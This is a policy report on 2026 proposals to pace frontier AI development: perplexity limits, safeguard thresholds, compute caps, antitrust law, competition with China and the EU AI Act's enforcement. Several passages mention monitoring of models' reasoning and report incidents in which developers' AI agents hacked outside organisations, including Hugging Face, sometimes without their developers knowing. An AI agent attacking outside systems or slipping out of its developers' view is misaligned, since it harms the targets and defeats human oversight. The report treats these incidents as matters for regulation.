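On the same day, OpenAI published two principles of its own. Under the first, developers would limit how smart superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Under the second, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

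The first principle goes further than Amodei's plan, in which restrictions loosen when the safety work succeeds. Altman and Brockman want a limit even on perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) includes a post in which Altman called this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

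| Plan | Who would decide | What it would limit | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Developers, or governments if they refused | Training of models beyond GPT-4 for six months | Governments, as a last resort |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Left open | Nothing yet; it would create tools for slowing automated AI research | Left open |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democracies, with government support | The rate of unchecked progress | Evaluators would check, and regulation would cover developers unwilling to join |
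| Amodei, November 2026 | Legislators and a qualified agency | Models without matching safeguards, and the use of new models in research | Government, with power to block releases and internal work |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "Society" in the end | How far AI exceeds people, and progress without safeguards | Left open |

Amodei's November plan is the only one that gives a public body the power to stop a particular model. It also depends the most on a legislature acting quickly.

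### Perplexity

A shared limit needs a measure that every developer accepts. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it gives a probability to everything that might come next. Perplexity depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came. For a text of *N* tokens, where the model gave the *i*-th one a probability of *pᵢ*,

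$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

If a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8. This means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a model that gives the second token 50% instead improves on this, with a log-perplexity of 0.87 and a perplexity of 2.4.

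On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured them on its internal code. The third column below converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (a geometric average), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
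|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki's argument depends on these tiny differences because small improvements in prediction have come with large new abilities that nobody could foresee from the score. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for alignment and monitoring to keep up. He therefore argues that developers should commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

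He named no score for the limit. He also did not say what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report summarised in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Pachocki concedes four problems with the measure. Scores are hard to compare because developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that the way a model divides text also affects its score. If another company's model splits the four-token text above into three longer tokens and assigns the whole text the same probability, its log-perplexity is 1.39 instead of 1.04. Averaging over characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. Pachocki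 expects they can find a way.

A second problem is that perplexity doesn't measure performance on any task people care about. An inspector could not tell from a score of 0.70 whether a model can hack into a bank.

Third, perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, which seems the most damaging problem with using it to set a limit. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 12 points in the last of those years alone, mostly with reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay just above GPT-4's perplexity, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of that progress. A limit would therefore need to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, as OpenAI suggests.

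The last problem is that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models near the lowest possible score. An agreed limit would then need to be very precise, even though the scores are uncertain. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the measurement.

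Microsoft's AI chief has also said that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Still, OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores, and it now has a reason to want others to publish theirs.

### Safeguards before each threshold

Amodei and OpenAI both want a developer to show that its safeguards are good enough before it goes past a capability threshold. In Holland & Knight's example, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment checks before the company develops or deploys it further. OpenAI would begin with monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

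Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a way for rivals to apply such a rule together. In their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, and resume once the models meet agreed safety conditions.

The rule is attractive because it slows companies only when there is something to fix. Unlike a fixed delay, it gives a company a commercial reason to put good people on its safety problems, since solving them early lets the company move on early.

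But somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic faced this problem under its own policy when its tests could neither rule out nor demonstrate a biological threat. OpenAI accepts that interpreting common standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". A company facing a delay that would cost it billions will have experts to argue that its model is safe, and the agency will often depend on that company for the evidence.

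### Caps on research computing

The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that developers use for AI research and development. A company could still use its other chips to serve customers, but it would have less computing power for experiments, training and running agents that do research. Another of the group's posts is titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

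Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, which he thinks is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. But he sees "many huge problems" with it, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements. He also doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, an agency would have to either block every model past the threshold for years or approve some based on safety arguments that nobody can properly assess. A cap would slow research without anyone first having to agree on whether a model is safe. Inspectors would count chips and check what they were running, which is difficult but doesn't require predicting how a new model will behave.

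The main weakness of a cap is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Write effective compute as the product of computing power *C* and the efficiency *A* of the methods that use it:

$$E = C \times A$$

If efficiency triples in a year and *C* stays fixed, effective compute triples. To hold that growth to a doubling, the regulator would have to cut the cap by a third every year. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a cap, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but nobody knows by how much. A METR employee writing as Tenobrus, whom thezvi quotes, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently, and perplexity reflects at least the part that occurs in pretraining.

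A cap also treats careful and careless developers alike, so it would not reward a company for better safeguards. It would slow safety research too, unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would bring back the difficulty of separating safety work from capabilities work. Enforcers would also have to distinguish research from serving customers, because a developer could have an outside firm run its experiments as a paying customer.

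The two approaches are compatible, and Amodei himself named training compute in September as something companies might limit. The disagreement is mostly about what regulators can judge reliably today. For the next year or two, a cap looks easier to enforce than a demand for proof of safety, though regulators could also use a rough test for obviously missing safeguards.

### When an agreement to slow down breaks competition law

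Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds per se, meaning without hearing the justification. Agreements to restrict output are one of these kinds, and a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

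A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, including class actions, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue whatever the federal government decides.

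The antitrust risk of a slowdown depends on how it is arranged. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that decides for itself to pause is fairly safe, even under public pressure. A formal pact between developers carries the greatest risk. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

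Felstead points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an unlawful agreement existed. On this account, the 2023 letter was legally safe partly because it was so weak. A public promise to act alone, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, has the same legal advantage and gives rivals just as little assurance.

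Congress could remove the conflict by ordering all frontier developers to stop at specified thresholds, because they would then be obeying a mandate and would not need to agree on anything. It could also exempt certain agreements from antitrust law, and companies can already get partial protection for joint research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can offer less. They can publish guidance, and the department can tell companies in a business-review letter how it views a specific plan. These steps limit what the agencies will do, but they can't create a new exemption or stop private lawsuits, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. In 2014 the two agencies issued a statement on sharing cybersecurity information, such as attack signatures and defences. It would be a useful template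 for sharing reports of dangerous model behaviour, but it's much less helpful for an agreement on when to train the next model.

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The companies nevertheless went on to ask Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, Koenig (2026) reported in October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

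The Justice Department has been more open to discussion. In April, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was willing to consider "creative solutions" but intended to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Stanley Woodward, who now leads the department's antitrust work, said in September that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Two former enforcers, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also see no need for an exemption.

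These officials are right about ordinary safety cooperation, such as joint testing or warnings about attacks. An agreement on how fast to develop AI is different, and none of them has said that it would be legal.

European law also restricts agreements that harm competition, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and a US waiver would not change that. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't keep new companies out or stop them growing, but that a deal to limit output or protect incumbents could be unlawful. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition in AI reduces risk (Perlman, 2026, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said he knew of no approach from Anthropic about its proposal,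 and that companies must prove that their services are safe whatever pace they choose (Ekonomist, *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*).

### Would pacing protect the incumbents?

Ferguson's suspicion fits an economic theory that a company may adopt a costly rule, then ask the government to impose it on everyone, in order to raise its rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) interprets Anthropic's embedded evaluators this way. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to how preachers and illegal sellers of alcohol both gained from bans on legal sales, and adds that in this case the preacher and the bootlegger are the same person. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that heavy rules would strangle young companies, and says that downloadable models may be the greatest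 long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The worry is reasonable for audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators. If complying cost $50 million a year, it would take about 0.1% of annualised revenue at a company earning $40 billion, but a quarter at one earning $200 million. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier developers, which protects most small companies until they approach the frontier and start to threaten the leaders.

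Limits on capability work differently, because the leader reaches them first. If a company four months behind can keep going while the leader waits at a threshold, the leader loses its advantage, which would be unusual in a cartel. But the company behind can't pass the leader without meeting the same conditions, so incumbents would trade some of their lead for protection against being suddenly overtaken.

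The design of a research cap matters just as much. If every company had the same maximum, smaller ones would be unaffected until they reached it, but cutting each company's present use by the same percentage would preserve the existing ranking.

OpenAI's thresholds could restrict downloadable models the most. If passing the first threshold requires developers to monitor a model in use, they may be unable to release its weights, because they can't monitor copies on other people's computers. OpenAI wants standards to accommodate different technical approaches, but it hasn't explained how they would accommodate downloadable models.

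A joint slowdown could also benefit incumbents without keeping anyone out of the market. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. If every leading developer delayed its next model, each could sell its current one for longer and put off the cost of a replacement, while customers waited longer for something better. This is close to the benefit of an ordinary cartel, although none of the plans would have the companies fix prices or limit sales of existing models.

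The main reply is that a rule against recklessness has to cover companies that wouldn't accept it voluntarily. The American Conservative quotes Amodei using this argument to call for regulating every US frontier developer. Il Foglio is right that the same demand would also suit a company trying to burden its rivals, so the demand alone is weak evidence of motive. A better test is whether the companies support versions that require them to give something up, such as equal caps, thresholds that stop the leader first, or a public agency that can block their own models. Amodei supports the last of these. His November plan also partly answers Ferguson, because companies wouldn't need an exemption to agree on speed limits among themselves if the law set those limits.

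The American Conservative also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, which was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. Government licensing would help, provided the agency, not the developer, chose which evaluator inspects each developer.

### Who should choose the pace

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". His objection would apply even if the companies did not want to harm competitors, because the pace of AI affects people who never elected the companies' executives, and a private agreement gives those people no say in it.

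The executives mostly agree. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In an earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, the company wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits of AI systems. It admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this, and the November proposal still doesn't include one.

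In their defence, these executives already set the pace when they decide what to train. A joint limit with a published threshold would at least let outsiders see the choice and argue about it. The companies also have information that legislators need. Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced the perplexity scores, for example, but supplying a measure is different from choosing the limit.

Il Foglio complains that Amodei never explains how he arrived at his forecast of a botnet within six to 12 months. If legislators act on such forecasts without being able to check them, executives will indirectly set the pace of AI development.

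The elected government has so far taken a different position from the companies. TheWrap reports that when reporters asked President Trump about the threat from AI on the weekend of Amodei's September proposal, he said that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". A developer may still slow down, since no law sets a minimum speed, but an industry-wide agreement to slow down against the president's wishes would be much harder to present as society's decision. Of the 2026 plans, only Amodei's November version would leave the final choice to public officials, and it depends on their support.

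### How much time China allows

A leading developer is usually one to four months ahead of its closest competitor. If all the American developers slowed down together, their nearest rival would be Chinese and about seven months behind, by Epoch AI's average. A domestic agreement would therefore give them several more months than a developer would have if it slowed down alone.

The time gained for safety work could be longer than the delay to AI progress. If American companies worked at half speed, a Chinese developer starting seven months behind would take 14 months to catch up. People would have those 14 months for safety work, and models would end up seven months less advanced than they would otherwise have been.

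All this assumes that Chinese developers keep their usual speed. They may slow down, because some of their progress seems to depend on American models. According to Semafor, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese groups from replicating their technology. By the earlier formula for rivals that change speed, a one-year American halt would delay the frontier by seven months if Chinese developers kept their usual speed, and by the full 12 months if they slowed to half speed. They could also speed up, if Beijing saw a chance to take the lead and paid for more chips.

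Amodei wants to protect democracies' lead by keeping export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial advantage in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier models, and should not squander it. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September plan shows how hard it is to combine export controls with an invitation to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper is an interested party, but Amodei does openly want China to stay behind.

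The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reporting channel. It could stop one side from mistaking an escaped model for an attack, but neither government has announced a limit on training or a way to inspect the other's data centres.

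Lifland thinks that Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do by itself. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He says little about international coordination in his November essay, although he doesn't claim that a domestic slowdown is enough. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, which would far outlast the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

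The risk in his plan is that the United States would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would agree, and would have less to offer in negotiations once it had already stopped. But if the United States keeps racing while it asks for a slowdown, China has little reason to believe the offer. A short pause with a fixed end would test China's response while limiting the loss, since a two-month pause would use up at most two months of a lead of about seven.

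Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Even the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the average lead over China, so his timetable probably depends on either Chinese cooperation or export controls that widen the lead considerably.

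## The European Union's AI Act and the time it took

European Union officials already have some of the powers that Amodei wants American law to create. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to examine the most capable AI models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their developers. These powers come from the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out.

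### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposes most EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which fitted this scheme badly because their developers don't know what customers will use them for.

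ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council agreed its position. The Council's text already mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the detail for later. The Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. In December the negotiators settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk".

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
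| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| March and May 2024 | The Parliament and the Council approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models |
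| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |

Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, does not limit how quickly developers may improve their models.

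The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request for information.

### Ten doublings

The Commission's enforcement powers start 1,929 days after it proposed the Act. METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models (the length of task they can complete in 50% of attempts) has doubled every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it would double nearly ten times between the proposal and the start of enforcement, roughly a 900-fold increase.

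| Stage | Days | Doublings at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to political deal | 961 | 4.9 |
| Deal to entry into force | 237 | 1.2 |
| Entry into force to first duties for general-purpose models | 366 | 1.9 |
| First duties to enforcement | 365 | 1.9 |
| Total | 1,929 | 9.8 |

The long-run rate probably understates recent growth. If horizons now double every four months, they doubled six times in the last two years rather than fewer than four.

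This count doesn't prove that the law is ten doublings out of date. METR measures mostly software tasks, so its results are weak evidence of whether a rule on hiring software or medical devices still works. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to a model of any ability, so it doesn't go out of date the way a numerical threshold does. The starting date also raises the count. Serious work on rules for general-purpose models began around the time of ChatGPT's release, and fewer than seven doublings fit between that release and August 2026. The count also measures only how long the process took, so a perfect law that took as long would get the same result.

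### Why the threshold counts computing power

The Act contains one number that can become outdated. A developer must assume that its model falls under the heavier duties if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

Lawmakers wanted to single out the most capable models. In 2023 there was no agreed test of general capability, so they used training compute as a practical substitute. A developer can calculate it in advance from its chips and training plan, so it knows which rules will apply before the model exists. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because compute is expensive, most universities and small companies fall below the threshold. In the Act's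 preamble, lawmakers described compute as only one of the relevant approximations of capability.

The link between the two has loosened since. For a language model, a common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 added relatively little. Yet on Epoch AI's index R1 matched o1-mini, which came out a year and a half after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A model well under the line was therefore more capable than the one that best represented the frontier when lawmakers were choosing it.

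Reinforcement learning counts towards the training compute total, since the preamble includes all methods meant to improve a model before deployment. But it can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Compute spent when the model is used doesn't count. A reasoning model may solve a problem in ten hours that it can't solve in ten seconds, though its training compute is the same in both cases.

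Better training methods further weaken the link between training compute and capability. If efficiency triples every year, a result that needed 10^25 operations in 2023 needs about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. Cheaper chips also let more companies reach 10^25. The threshold can then cover models far behind the frontier while excluding some that are better than GPT-4 was.

In December 2023, the Commission said the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models it believed were above it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross it in the coming months. An exact total is hard to give because developers rarely publish their training compute. A much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Epoch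 AI had found at least 201 models at that scale, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under powers the Act gives it. The delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the criteria, and the Act requires it to take account of better algorithms and hardware.

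The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power yet. Experts and national governments had urged an update by April, but Bertuzzi reported that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The figure was still 10^25 in the amended text of July 2026, and there is no sign of a change since. Part of the difficulty is that the threshold now covers some models that are no longer near the frontier and misses more efficient ones like R1. Raising it would ease the first problem but worsen the second. Lowering it would give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, many more companies to oversee.

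The Commission can partly get around this by designating a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Designation works well for unusual cases, but somebody has to notice the model first, whereas developers must notify the Commission themselves when a model meets the compute threshold.

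### A code written with the companies

Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. Work began in September 2024, and the Code went through three drafts. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act and three weeks before the duties began.

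Developers had their own workshops with the people who wrote the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave them privileged access. Developers had a deeper influence on the form of the rules. The chapter on safety and security requires each developer to write a safety framework, define its own levels of risk and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing this voluntarily. The Code also requires them to give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, and normally to bring in outside evaluators.

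The main American developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as did Mistral, the leading French developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Until an official European standard exists, a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

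This is co-regulation, because the state enforces the duties and the companies write much of what those duties mean in practice. The arrangement has weakened slightly since 2025, because the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU, which might have bound Meta. The Commission can still write common rules itself if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate.

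The arrangement depends heavily on what developers report about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November, arguing that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The complaint seems right, because a developer that sets its own limit and judges its own evidence has a lot of room to reach the answer it wants, even if it must submit its documentation to the EU.

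### The 2026 delay

The Omnibus is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were due to comply from 2 August 2026 and now have until 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The duties for frontier models kept their original dates.

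Parliament and Council gave two main reasons. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise companies. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without standards, each company would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means and hope that a regulator later agreed.

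Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready, so the same problem could return in 2027. But fixed dates also prevent late standards from delaying the law indefinitely.

The EU passed the postponement far faster than the original Act. The European Commission proposed it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), dated 19 November 2025, and the law took effect 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The original Act took 1,198 days from proposal to entry into force. The EU can evidently legislate quickly, although an amendment is much easier to agree on than a new system of regulation, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone.

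The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, barely a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The harm was specific and already visible, so lawmakers had much less to argue about than they would over a limit on the pace of AI.

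### The first enforcement

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the duties for frontier models had applied for nearly a year, but the Commission could not enforce them for about another three weeks. The detailed procedure for examining models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The procedure covers how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts to help.

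On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Until then its supervision had been very cooperative, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. All the companies had replied by early November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

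In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since.

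"Investigating" may be too strong a word for this. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 9 November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the first step is always a request for information and that the Commission could still open an investigation. By early December there was no public sign of a fine or a restriction on any frontier model.

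Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This seriously limits any law that relies on reporting, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the July attack before tracing it to its own agents, whatever the deadline.

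Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing of very capable models but doesn't say who must do it. The expectation that outside experts will be involved comes mainly from the Code of Practice, so it may be harder to enforce against a company that hasn't signed the Code.

A bigger legal dispute concerns where the incidents took place. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this puts what happens in a laboratory test outside the Act's scope, as Constantin explains. The Commission has a counterargument, because Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The exemption is also weaker for a model that is already on sale. But one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

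If the lawyers are right, the Act doesn't cover much of the work that sets the pace of AI. A regulator that can act only when a model goes on sale in Europe may be acting after the model has already helped develop its successor, as Anthropic's unreleased models have been doing. Even a ban on selling a model in Europe wouldn't stop its developer from using it in California, though losing such a large market would give the company a strong reason to cooperate.

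### Where the time went

Lawmakers negotiated for about half of the 1,929 days between proposal and enforcement. Formal approval, translation and publication took another eighth. Lawmakers deliberately set aside the remaining 731 days, or 38% of the total, as a transition. Developers got a year to prepare for their duties, and the Commission had to wait a further year before it could enforce them. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension matters little at the frontier, where developers replace their main products within months.

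The negotiations took longer because lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had barely covered. Some of that delay was useful, because a law passed quickly in 2022 would have contained almost nothing about the companies that now set the pace.

Staffing delayed the work after the law was in force. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Anthropic moved more people than that from other work to safety and security within a few weeks that year. In the Omnibus, lawmakers told the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical staff to do its job within a reasonable time.

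One such delay left the Commission without a Scientific Panel for ten of the twelve months before its enforcement powers began. During that year, the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to look into possible violations, according to MLex. Applications to join the panel closed in mid-September 2025, but the Commission didn't appoint its 60 members until the following June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement on 9 October, three months after the Hugging Face attack.

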